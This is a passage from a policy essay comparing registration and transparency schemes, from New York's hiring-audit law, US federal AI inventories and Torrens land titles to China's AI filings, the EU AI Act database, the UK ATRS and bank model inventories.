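The employers' replies show how much depends on the definition. Of the 26 that answered, 23 told the researchers that the law did not apply to them. Most may have been right, but no outsider could check. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered, which looks like the kind of caution the formula leaves out.

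Employers have more reason to stay quiet than just the cost of an audit. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, though it is unclear what the law counts as one violation. If the chance of detection is 1 in 17, the expected penalty is about $32,000. But publishing a bad result could give a rejected applicant evidence for a much more expensive discrimination suit.

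The published results look suspiciously good. Audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.8, and American regulators treat anything lower as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This is fairly good evidence that companies publish selectively, though it doesn't show how often they do.

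A longer search did not resolve the problem. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 44 reports by November 2024. They found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue, although more than 98 per cent of those companies reportedly use software to track applicants. Some of that software only stores applications, so the share of companies with a duty to publish is lower, but how much lower is unknown.

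New York has no central register of audits. Creating one would make audits easier to find, but it would not reveal employers that had decided they were out of scope, unless they had to register that decision too. Wright and colleagues would rather remove most of the discretion by covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer claims to use it. That would work better than registering employers' decisions, because an outsider can find out what a tool does much more easily than how much weight a manager gives it.

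### Presumed high-impact, but judged not to be

American federal agencies also choose their own labels. OMB's memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* sets out the minimum safeguards for high-impact uses. Some kinds of use are presumed to be high-impact, but an agency can decide that a particular case doesn't meet the definition. The inventory labels these cases separately as "Presumed High-Impact, but Not High-impact".

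AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a public register built from OMB's data file, counts 445 entries in the 2025 inventory that agencies accept as high-impact and 110 that agencies acknowledge are presumed high-impact but classify as not high-impact. Agencies therefore set the presumption aside in at least about a fifth of the cases where they acknowledged it applied (110 of 555). The share may be higher because some of the 445 may never have been on the list of presumed uses.

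A fifth may not be too many, because a broad presumption is bound to cover some harmless tools. But OMB's list of every field that an entry can contain includes only a multiple-choice question about impact, with no field for the agency to justify its answer. A reader might find a clue to the agency's reasons in the description of the tool's purpose or output. By contrast, even the shortened European entry has to name the condition that the provider relies on.

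An agency's choice of label also determines which further questions it has to answer. OMB asks about testing, independent review and appeals only for fully deployed uses that the agency itself calls high-impact. An agency that wrongly labels a use as not high-impact skips the questions most likely to expose the mistake. It also doesn't face a European-style fine, so the penalty for a wrong label is mostly embarrassment and the cost of adding safeguards later.

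FedScoop reported that high-impact disclosures varied substantially between agencies. By AI Analytics' count, the Department of Veterans Affairs labeled 215 of its 367 entries high-impact, while the Department of Health and Human Services labeled 2 of its 447. Some of this gap must be real, since Veterans Affairs treats patients and decides benefit claims, while the health department does a lot of research. But the health department also runs Medicare and a hospital service for Native Americans, so two seems very low.

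Some labels also show signs of honest uncertainty. In its earlier inventory, the Department of Justice (2025) explained that it had applied the presumptions then in force and would keep reassessing its labels as uses and policies changed. The department also appears to have listed PATTERN, a tool for assessing the risk of reoffending, twice under different risk labels. This probably reflects uncertainty too, since an agency trying to hide a tool would be unlikely to list it twice. It is more likely that two offices read the same definition differently.

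### Telling the explanations apart

A registrant may put a tool in a lighter category, or leave it off the list, for at least four reasons. It may have misclassified the tool to save money, made an honest judgement in a doubtful case, redesigned the tool so that the heavier category no longer applies, or stopped using it. These call for different responses, but the public list rarely shows which reason applies.

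| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Misclassification | The product does something that the entry denies, or the sales pitch to customers contradicts the filing |
| Honest doubt | A reasoned assessment that predates the launch; questions to the regulator; similar firms reaching different answers |
| Redesign | Version records showing that a feature disappeared and stayed out |
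| Withdrawal | A cancelled contract, and a new procedure that works without the tool |

To find out whether registrants choose the wrong category to save money or because they are confused, an authority could classify a random sample of products without seeing the registrants' labels. Suppose it checked 200 products and disagreed with 38 of the labels. If 20 were too light and 18 too heavy, the rules are probably just unclear. If 36 were too light and 2 too heavy, the saving is probably influencing the choice. Even then, the authority couldn't conclude that 36 firms had lied, because people easily believe an answer that saves them €200,000. It would need the documents in the table to decide about any one firm.

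Redesigning a system to leave a regulated category can serve the law's purpose or evade it. The Commission's draft guidelines treat software that assesses a company's creditworthiness as outside the high-risk category, provided that it isn't meant to evaluate anyone's personal finances. A provider that leaves the category by removing the owner's personal data also removes much of the risk to the owner. New York's rule allows a change that few applicants would notice. An employer that gives a tool's score 50 per cent of the weight, experience 30 per cent and education 20 per cent is covered. If it changes the weights to 40, 40 and 20, the score no longer counts for more than any other criterion, and the employer can stop publishing audits. As with French firms that report 49 employees, an inspector would also have to check that the change happened in practice and not only on paper.

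Some New York employers have withdrawn their tools even though the city was not enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city but still used them elsewhere. Whether this helps applicants depends on what replaces the software, since human recruiters discriminate too and nobody has to audit them. These withdrawals also make the search results harder to interpret, because an employer that has stopped using its tool and one that is hiding it both publish nothing. Vendors' customer records would distinguish the two, but Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers and does not require vendors to report their customers.

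## Why anyone registers: legal title, market access and permission

New York's hiring law gives employers little reason to publish an audit except the risk of a fine. Officials who enforce a register through fines first have to find the people who stayed out of it, and the register doesn't list them. Some registers have much less of this problem because people want to be in them. Land registries are the oldest examples, and how keen owners are to register depends on what they gain from an entry.

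### Evidence of ownership, or ownership itself

Most American counties record deeds, the documents by which one person transfers land to another. The county recorder files a copy of each deed without judging whether the seller owned the land. The register is a collection of evidence that people can use in a dispute.

Suppose Ann sells a field to Ben. Ben becomes the owner when Ann hands him a valid deed, even if he never records it. But if Ann dishonestly sells the field again to Carla, who has never heard of Ben, and Carla records her deed first, the courts will normally treat Carla as the owner. Ben may still think recording isn't worth the fee if he trusts Ann, for example because she is his mother. Recording doesn't guarantee that Carla owns the field, because her deed is only as good as the ones before it. Her lawyer has to trace the field back through decades of sales, looking for a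 forged signature or a forgotten heir, and she will probably buy insurance in case the lawyer missed one.

Robert Torrens, a former customs official in South Australia, wanted to make that search unnecessary, and the colony adopted his system in 1858. A Torrens register has one page for each parcel of land. The person on the page owns the parcel because the page names them, with a few exceptions, such as fraud. A sale then works like this:

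1. Ann signs a transfer and Ben pays her. Ben has a claim against Ann, but Ann is still the legal owner.
2. Ben takes the transfer to the registrar, who checks that Ann is the person on the page and replaces her name with his. Ben becomes the owner at that moment.
3. If Carla gets there first, she becomes the owner instead, provided she took no part in a fraud. Ben can sue Ann for his money, but he can't get the field.
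4. When the owner wants to sell or borrow, the buyer or the bank reads the page and doesn't need to look behind it. If the registrar has made a mistake, the state normally compensates whoever loses by it.

A buyer who doesn't file under this system doesn't legally own the land he paid for, so he has a strong reason to file even if no inspector ever visits.

The benefit of registering still has to justify the expense and effort. From the 1890s, around twenty American states offered optional Torrens registration of land titles. An owner who wanted it usually had to go to court first to prove the title, while ordinary recording was cheap and worked well enough. Few owners registered, and most of those states later abolished the system.

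### Rights that fit no parcel

Once ownership of land depends on a written record, any right missing from that record is in danger. Scott illustrates this in *Seeing Like a State* with an imaginary village. Each family may grow only certain crops on certain plots during the main growing season, and the village redistributes the plots every seven years. After the harvest, the fields become common land, where anyone may glean, graze animals or plant a quick dry-season crop. A cadastral map, which divides land into parcels and assigns each one an owner, can't show most of these rights. A patient surveyor could write them all down, but the record would be useless to an official who wants to send one tax bill per field.

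In 1954 Kenya's colonial government adopted a plan to replace arrangements like these with individual titles. The plan, by an agricultural official named Roger Swynnerton, was to merge African farmers' scattered plots and register an owner for each holding. The government pushed the programme hardest in the Kikuyu areas during the Mau Mau uprising, when many of the men who might have disputed a claim were in detention camps. Local committees decided who held what, and officials usually registered one man, the head of the household. Under custom, wives had plots to farm, younger sons expected a share, and tenants known as *ahoi* had permission to cultivate, but most of these rights were never registered.

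The law then made the omissions hard to repair. Under the Registered Land Act of 1963, a court could correct an entry obtained by fraud or mistake, but not if it was the first registration of that land. In *Esiroyo v Esiroyo* (1973), Kenya's High Court ruled for a registered father against his sons, holding that registration had extinguished their customary rights. Other judges avoided this result by treating the registered man as a trustee for his family. Parliament replaced the 1963 Act in 2012.

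The best-known case for titling comes from the Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto. In *The Mystery of Capital* (2000), he argued that the world's poor already held land and buildings worth about $9.3 trillion, but couldn't borrow against them because they had no documents proving they owned them. He called this "dead capital". He thought formal law should start from the informal rules people already followed, which the Kenyan programme mostly failed to do.

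The evidence supports titling better than it supports de Soto's explanation. Titles seem to help mostly because people stop worrying about losing their land. Frank Place and Shem Migot-Adholla (1998) studied farms in two Kenyan districts and found that registration had only weak links with credit and crop yields. Sebastian Galiani and Ernesto Schargrodsky (2010) studied something close to an experiment in a poor suburb of Buenos Aires. Squatters had settled on land with several private owners, and the province expropriated it to give the squatters titles. Some owners accepted the compensation and others fought in court for years, so neighbouring families ended up with or without a title for reasons unrelated to the families. Those with titles improved their houses more and their children got more schooling, but they hardly borrowed more. In Rwanda, Daniel Ayalew Ali, Klaus Deininger and Markus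 Goldstein (2014) found that a registration pilot led people to do much more to protect the soil and improved access to land for legally married women.

No AI register confers ownership, but one that gave registrants a real advantage could exclude people in a similar way to registers that do. For example, a loose group of volunteers may maintain an open model that thousands of people use. If the form requires a company to sign as the provider, a firm that repackages the model can register but the volunteers can't.

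### Journals that refused unregistered trials

Medical journals made registration valuable without changing anyone's property rights. Drug companies used to publish mainly the trials that went well. If every trial is publicly listed before its results are known, readers can notice when the results are never published. Since 1997, American law had required registration for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases, and the official registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. But the law set no penalty, and many sponsors didn't comply.

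In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included the editors of *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that their journals would stop publishing unregistered trials. From July 2005, researchers had to register new trials before enrolling the first patient, and they had until 13 September to register trials already under way. Deborah Zarin, Tony Tse and Nicholas Ide (2005) found that the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose by 73 per cent, from 13,153 in May 2005 to 22,714 in October. New registrations rose from about 30 a week to about 220.

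There was no comparison group, and the journals weren't the only source of pressure. New York's attorney general had sued GlaxoSmithKline in 2004 for concealing unfavourable results about an antidepressant, and the company had agreed to publish its trials. Still, the journals very likely caused most of the rise, because it came suddenly around the editors' deadline, after years of a legal duty with no penalty.

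The policy was easy to apply because researchers came to the editors, who only had to ask for a registration number and didn't have to search for unregistered trials. A company that hopes to publish a good result has to register the trial before it knows the result, so it also leaves a record of trials it would later prefer not to disclose. If researchers could have registered when they submitted the article, the registry would have contained mostly successes.

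A gatekeeper that requires registration helps only if it checks for it. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues (2009) looked at 323 trials in three fields of medicine, all published in journals in 2008. They found no registration for 89, and another 48 were registered only after the study ended. Some of the journals had never adopted the editors' policy.

The parties best placed to act as gatekeepers for AI are those a developer can't easily do without, such as app stores, cloud companies and large customers. China already uses app stores this way.

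### China's two procedures

China's original algorithm filing looks like ordinary registration. The 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms gives a company ten working days after it begins offering a service to file, so the rule doesn't provide for approval before launch. The company describes the service and the type of algorithm and uploads a security self-assessment. Sheehan and Du found that it must also name each dataset used in training, give its source, and declare whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. It doesn't appear to hand over the code. Officials may have learned little from these filings at first. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which staff from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had to explain their algorithms to the regulator using metaphors and simplified language.

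The 2023 generative AI rules refer to the same filing procedure in almost the same words, but in practice the regulator created a second, much harder procedure alongside it. Bit Wise reconstructed this second procedure from official documents and interviews with lawyers who had guided companies through it.

| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Within ten working days after launch, under the 2022 rule | Before public launch |
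| Documents | Description, data sources, self-assessment | Self-assessment, user agreement, rules for labelling data, blocked keywords, test questions |
| Official testing | Little or none | Repeated, through test accounts |
| Difficulty | Largely a formality | Can take many rounds |

A company first runs its own tests on the model. Under a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, the company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions and draw a sample of at least 1,000. The model must answer at least 90 per cent of the sample acceptably. It must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample from a separate set of questions that it should not answer. A national standard with much the same approach took effect in November 2025.

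The company then sends its documents to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration and creates accounts that officials can use to question the model. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that outside agencies do this testing for the regulator. There is no official account of what the testers ask, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected political and other forbidden content to come first. If the testers dislike the answers, the company trains the model further and the testers question it again. Sources disagree on whether companies or officials start the process and whether provincial offices run tests or just forward the papers to Beijing, possibly because the procedure varies between provinces.

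Passing the full procedure has commercial value beyond the right to launch. A company whose product only calls a filed model can use the lighter local registration, so developers of filed models can sell other firms a way to avoid the full procedure. In its notices, the regulator also tells these companies to display the name and filing number of the model they use, which gives customers at least some reason to ask why a number is missing.

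### Registration or licence

Scholars of Chinese AI policy disagree about whether to call this process registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, wrote that many firms are "merely required to register their security assessment filings with local offices". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, thinks regulators came to treat the process as "more like a licensing regime than a simple registration process", because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise compared the two accounts and concluded that officials get access before launch and can keep a product offline.

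Sheehan is probably right about generative models that the public can use. If a company can't launch until an official is satisfied, the procedure is in effect a licence, whatever the regulation calls it. Zhang's description is a much better fit for the original algorithm filing and for the local registration of products that run on another company's filed model.

A lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail the procedure, because if it doesn't pass, it adjusts its model and tries again. This makes the procedure harsher than a licence in one respect, since a company may keep waiting without ever getting a refusal, with reasons, that it could challenge.

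The disagreement is hard to settle because the regulator publishes only successful filings. A list of 100 accepted services looks the same whether 105 companies applied or 400 did. Hazari could criticise India's industrial licensing in the 1960s because he had the committee's papers and could compare applications with approvals. To do the same for China, a researcher would need the number of applications, the time each one took and the changes officials demanded. Companies know some of this but have good reason to stay on friendly terms with the regulator.

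Bit Wise's 2024 account already needs some revision. It says companies typically took the same model through both procedures, one after the other. *China Trends and Developments* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), written for the law firm Fangda Partners, instead describes a "dual filing" that divides a product by component. A product with a chatbot, a search algorithm and a ranking algorithm needs a generative AI filing with the provincial office for the chatbot, and algorithm filings with the central regulator for the other two. Practice may have changed since 2024, or the newer description may be simpler than what companies experience.

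Enforcement now looks firmer. According to Yin and colleagues, the regulator may take down public services that haven't filed, particularly those with many users or illegal content, and app stores must check that a service complies before listing it. Companion chatbots that imitate people need a separate security assessment once they reach certain size thresholds, such as a million registered users. Products that depend on foreign online services or infrastructure get a more cautious review, because those services are outside Chinese jurisdiction and often lack the content controls China requires.

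The app store rule resembles the journals' policy. Officials no longer have to find an unfiled chatbot among thousands, because the developer brings it to the store. A service offered through a website could still avoid this check, so takedowns remain necessary.

Bit Wise reported in 2024 that the regulator was struggling with the number of filings and was considering a full review only for riskier models. The lighter local registration has spread since then, which is consistent with that plan. If the regulator is following it, China now has something close to a licensing system for the models and something close to a register for many of the products that other companies build on them.

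### When European registration takes effect

The European Union also requires registration before market access. But the European Commission's *Article 49*, the current text of the duty, requires only an entry, not an official's approval.

The registration duty still applies from 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official publication of the Digital Omnibus, postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and registration is in the fifth. Henning (2026), in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, noted that companies might therefore have to register by 2 August. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* also treats the duty as formally in force.

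In practice, the key date is still 2 December 2027, when the high-risk classification starts to apply. The Act's fine for failing to register also depends on a postponed article, so a provider that registers nothing today is unlikely to face a penalty.

The second postponed date, 2 August 2028, adds few entries to the database because it covers AI in regulated products, which providers mostly don't have to register.

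A prototype of the database, the European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database*, was online in August 2026. It is headed "POC", presumably for "proof of concept", but its welcome text describes it as the official database. The text also describes it as offering "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU", which overstates the coverage, since private companies don't have to register their use of a system. The actual database is due in the second half of 2027. If it is a few months late, the duty to register will take practical effect before there is anywhere to register.

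According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company will first register as a provider and prove its identity with documents that vary between countries. It will then fill in an online form for each system and supply the system's instructions for use and EU declaration of conformity, in which the provider states that the system meets the Act's requirements. Some biometric systems will also need a certificate from an independent testing body, but for all other systems, registration will rely mostly on the provider's own statements.

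A provider can't honestly sign that declaration until it knows how to meet the requirements, and the technical standards that would help are late. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

European providers will have one strong commercial reason to register, which is access to public buyers. A public authority that finds a high-risk system missing from the database must not use it, and must tell the provider or distributor. When the authority registers its own use of a system, it has to select that system from the existing entries. A firm that wants to sell to job centres or police forces therefore needs an entry. The Act gives private buyers no duty to check. A supermarket may lawfully buy a hiring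 tool without looking at the database, and if the entry is missing, only an authority or a competitor is likely to notice. If large private employers also had to check, it would take them a few minutes per purchase.

Tying registration to market entry also gives firms a reason to launch before the rules start, because most older systems are exempt. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warning that this incentive is greatest for the riskiest systems because they face the most obligations. The postponement gave firms another sixteen months to use the exemption.

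### The Dutch register without a general legal duty

The Netherlands has built a large algorithm register without requiring registration by law. It held 675 algorithms on 1 January 2025 and 1,000 by 9 September, according to the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). Parliament had asked whether it was time for a legal duty, and the state secretary, Eddie van Marum, replied in this letter that it was not yet time.

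Van Marum relied on several forms of accountability instead. The government would turn its existing guidance on algorithms into a set of norms that an independent auditor could check. The leaders of each public body would answer to the elected politicians above them, such as a municipal council, for the auditor's statement. That would inform the national supervisor, a directorate of the Dutch data protection authority. He also asked the government's internal audit service to test the quality and completeness of the entries, and ministries now report their progress every year.

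These plans probably do not explain the growth in 2025, because most had not yet been carried out. Pressure from parliament is a more likely cause. Members had passed several motions about the register since its launch, and ministries had promised to enter their high-risk systems by the end of the year. Ministers have reason to keep such promises, since the same members will ask again. The growth is also weak evidence of new use of algorithms, because many entries probably describe software that was already running.

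This kind of pressure works best where someone keeps asking about the register. A municipal council with part-time members and a housing shortage may never ask, and a municipality that registers nothing breaks no Dutch law. Van Marum acknowledged the risk he was taking when he said that complete and correct registration depends on solid oversight.

When he wrote the letter, Dutch public bodies expected a European duty to register their high-risk systems from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus has since effectively delayed that duty to December 2027. Even then, it won't cover most of the algorithms the Dutch wanted to see, such as those of the Ministry of Finance, which classed none of its own as high-risk. Registration of these algorithms will still depend on promises, audits and questions from politicians.

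### Proposals for a registry or an approval rule

In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of large AI models. Developers would give a government office information about each model, with protection for trade secrets, and nobody could lawfully offer an unregistered one. The registry's first purpose would be to let the government know which models exist, so that legislators could attach safety conditions later if they needed to. The office wouldn't have to judge whether a model was safe.

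Supporters of a register like this can reasonably say that a government shouldn't write detailed rules for models it knows nothing about. A sceptic would reply that the register can turn into a licence without much debate. China's experience gives some support to both views. Sheehan and Du wrote in 2022 that officials could use even a skeletal registry to learn what information they lacked and as a basis for demanding more. Within about two years the regulator was testing generative models before launch, under rules whose wording had barely changed. A law creating a register could limit this risk by stating that an entry takes effect when the developer files it, and that blocking a model needs a separate decision with reasons and a right of appeal.

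American politicians have recently moved towards requiring government permission for AI models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in the AI policy publication Transformer. Two other major proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government block dangerous models. None of the three had become law by early December, and none would override stronger state laws. An earlier Senate draft would have let the government block models and also overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

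The executive branch may already have moved toward licensing AI models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the Trump administration's framework for these models a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had not published the framework when Conner wrote in October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. As in China, people have to infer from practice whether companies need permission.

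An approval rule gives developers a much stronger reason to file than a registry with a modest fine does, because a company that has spent billions on a model will file the form it needs in order to sell it. But the government then has to decide each case, which requires skilled testers, far more staff than a registry needs, and a way to prevent backlogs. It also has to take responsibility for its mistakes, as the state does when a Torrens registrar records the wrong owner.

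An approval rule that begins at release could also widen the gap in registries' coverage of internal models. If approval is slow or uncertain, a company may keep its strongest model for its own researchers for longer.

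## What an entry records and how it goes out of date

A company will file an entry if it must do so before selling its product, but it usually gains nothing by making the entry informative or correcting it a year later. How much a reader can learn from the entry depends on the questions on the form and whether the answers are still true.

### The questions on each form

Names and dates are the easiest answers to check. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) has a field for the supplier's number in the national company register, where anyone can look up the supplier's directors and accounts. The American inventory has fields for the vendor's name and the date a tool went into operation, which a reader can compare with contract notices and press releases.

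Registrants judge a system's purpose and risk themselves, and a true answer can still mislead. "Supports caseworkers" could describe a program whose advice caseworkers always follow or one whose advice they ignore. To tell which, a reader would need to know how often staff overrule the program, and no scheme has a separate field for that. Most forms also leave out error rates, the number of people affected and changes since launch.

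| | EU, high-risk system | UK ATRS | US inventory | China, generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Provider's name and address | Name, company number and role | Vendor's name | Company's name |
| Underlying model | No field | Name and version | No field | Filed model's number, for products built on one |
| Error rates | Only in the attached instructions | Model performance | No field | Test results, in the closed file |
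| People affected | No field | Frequency and scale of use | No field | Not on the public list |
| Changes since launch | Current status | Phase and maintenance | Stage of development | A few amended filings |

The EU's form covers error rates indirectly, because most providers must attach instructions for use, which have to state how accurate the system is. That figure comes from the provider's own tests, so it may not hold in a particular job centre.

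OMB's list has 23 fields for an ordinary entry and nine more for deployed high-impact uses. Seven of those nine are multiple choice. An agency can therefore report that it tested a tool before deployment without revealing what the tests found.

A Chinese generative AI filing, with its test questions and self-assessment, probably contains the most evidence, but the public list shows little more than the service, company, province, filing number and date.

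The British form has the best questions. Tier 1 is a description in a few sentences for the general public. Tier 2 gives experts such as journalists and academics detail on the responsible official, the tool's role in decisions, the models, the data and the risks, according to Data in government's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?* (2021), published at the launch. Most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information, according to the UK government's guidance for officials, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023).

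The same guidance contains an example record, more detailed than real ones tend to be, for an invented council tool that allocates about 3,000 school places a year. The imaginary council gives that number, names the tool's two models and their purposes, and publishes the fairness score below which it would reconfigure the tool. It also counts how often staff overrule the tool and how often parents appeal successfully.

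### From a voluntary template to 125 records

The British government published the first version of the standard on 29 November 2021, and for more than two years almost nobody used it. On 6 February 2024 the government made it compulsory for departments, starting with 16 ministries and the tax authority. The requirement is government policy and is not set out in statute.

Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous twelve months. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counted 125 in April 2026, all but nine of them published since the start of 2025. Much of that growth must come from first records for old tools, as in the Dutch register.

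In December 2025, departments met a target to publish a record for every in-scope tool they had identified by March of that year. The target excluded arm's-length bodies and any tool adopted after March, so Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* overstates the result when it calls it "a full picture" of data and algorithms in central government services.

### A claimant reads the record

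Since 2021 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model to flag possibly fraudulent requests for Universal Credit advances. Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants normally wait about five weeks for their first payment, but they can ask for an advance in the meantime and repay it later. The model is one of the most consequential tools in the repository. Its ATRS record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, dates from 16 December 2025, more than four years after the tool came into use.

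A claimant whose advance is late could learn a fair amount from the entry. The model, trained on the outcomes of past requests, uses details of the claim to estimate the probability of fraud. It refers the riskiest requests to an official, who decides whether to pay. The official also receives some requests from a random control group and doesn't know which are which, a sensible precaution against deferring to the model. If the official approves a request that the model referred, the money typically arrives one day later than an automatic payment would. A claimant can appeal against a refusal or ask again.

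She couldn't learn whether the model had referred her own request, because the record describes the tool and not individual cases. She also couldn't learn which details of her claim raised the score. DWP withheld 17 fields under the exemption for information that could hamper the prevention or detection of crime. This is a fair reason to hide the data behind the scores, since a fraudster could adjust a claim to lower its score. DWP also withheld the number of requests the model scores, and it is much harder to see how a fraudster would profit from knowing that. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, puts the figure at around one million people in a year.

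The main performance figure in the record is that the model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection. This reveals little about how often the model is wrong, because the record doesn't include the fraud rate among randomly chosen requests. If that rate were 2 per cent, about 6 per cent of the requests the model referred would be fraudulent, and the other 94 per cent would come from honest people. If it were 20 per cent, most referrals would be correct.

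According to Trendall, DWP's most senior official later told MPs that staff had rejected around 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years, saving less than £5 million. DWP's record mentions only "measurable savings". If it also gave the total number of requests the model flagged, readers could use the 7,000 figure to estimate a rough error rate.

DWP writes that it has "minimal concerns" about discrimination and links to a fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), that gives more cause for concern. The model referred foreign nationals more often than British ones, though officials then rejected a similar share of the referrals in each group. That similarity is only partly reassuring. Suppose the model refers 10 of every 1,000 British claimants and 20 of every 1,000 foreign ones, and officials reject 30 per cent of the referrals in each group. Then 7 British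 claimants and 14 foreign ones go through an extra check before getting money that officials approve.

For some older age groups, the model made more referrals and a smaller share of them were correct. DWP concluded that the model was working less effectively than expected and promised to retrain it. DWP had no usable measure for race, sex or disability, because too few of the claimants referred had answered the optional equality questions.

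The record came out five months after that promise but does not show whether DWP had kept it. A change in the model's version number would have been a useful clue, but the version number is one of the 17 withheld fields.

Some of the completed fields don't answer the question either. Under "Model output", DWP repeats a passage about how it mixes referrals. Under "Risks and mitigations", it repeats that its concerns are minimal and names no risk. The central ATRS team reviews each draft, but under the guidance it checks for plain language and completed fields and does not vouch for the tool, so a repeated sentence can pass.

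The scheme also gives people no way to complain about withheld fields. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that departments risk "marking their own homework". People can still make a freedom-of-information request, but it may take many months, which is too long to help someone with bills to pay this week.

### What changes after someone files

Even a full and honest entry describes a tool as it was when someone filled in the form. Suppose a tax office tries out a chatbot that answers general questions, and publishes an accurate entry for it. Over the next two years:

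- The supplier replaces the underlying model with a newer one.
- Staff rewrite the chatbot's instructions, the hidden text that tells the model how to behave, so that it now suggests which allowances to claim.
- A developer connects it to taxpayers' files, so that it can change an address.
- The pilot, which had 500 users, becomes the normal way to contact the office.
- The office switches to a different product and forgets about the entry.

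The chatbot's name and supplier stay the same until the last step, so the fields that an outsider can most easily check would still be correct long after the description had become wrong.

A small change to an AI system can have a large effect on its behavior. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. xAI said the cause was a change to the chatbot's instructions, which was live for about 16 hours, and not the underlying model. An entry that recorded only the model would have remained accurate during that time but would not have shown the change.

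The rules on updating differ a good deal.

| Scheme | After a change | When use ends |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk system | Keep the entry up to date; no set number of days | Change the status |
| UK ATRS | Review every few months, as a recommendation | Mark the record as retired |
| US inventory | Correct it in the next yearly list | List it once more as retired |
| China, algorithm filing | Amend within ten working days | Cancel within twenty working days |

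China has the strictest deadline, but a deadline only helps if a change to the system affects an answer on the form. The American inventory has no field for the underlying model, so if the tax office's supplier replaced the model, the office might have nothing to correct. OMB sets a shorter deadline for waivers of the minimum safeguards, which agencies must report within 30 days.

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Because a planned change may not count, providers have a reason to describe future changes broadly at the start. Replacing one model with a slightly better one may or may not qualify.

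Readers can sometimes reconstruct changes from old versions. The British repository keeps earlier editions of each record in an archive, and the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* still includes the 2024 file alongside the 2025 file. To find out what happened between two yearly files, a reader would have to ask the agency.

In Australia, agencies publish a general statement about their use of AI, and an outside website saves each version. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Education* shows that the department rewrote its statement in April 2026. The new text left out an earlier commitment that the public would not interact with a chatbot, along with several examples of how staff used AI. An AI model writes the tracker's summaries, so they are worth checking against the two texts. Someone who read only the current statement could not tell that the commitment had existed.

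### How banks keep their inventories

Banks have much more practice at keeping such a list current, partly because an outdated model can lose them a great deal of money. In the United States the practice grew around SR 11-7, supervisory guidance issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. This definition covers a spreadsheet that forecasts loan losses but excludes a database that only stores account balances.

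An entry in the style of SR 11-7 might look like this (the bank is invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimates the chance that a small firm will miss loan payments |
| Importance | High |
| Permitted use | Loans up to $250,000; not for setting interest rates |
| Inputs | Company accounts; output of the bank's unemployment model |
| Owner | Head of small-business lending |
| Last validated | March 2026 |
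| Next validation | March 2027 |
| Open problems | Untested on firms less than two years old |

Most AI registers lack several of these fields. The recorded limit on use lets a reviewer notice when lenders start using the model to set interest rates. The recorded input from another model shows which entries to recheck if the unemployment model turns out to be faulty. The validation dates make ageing visible by letting anyone see when a check is overdue.

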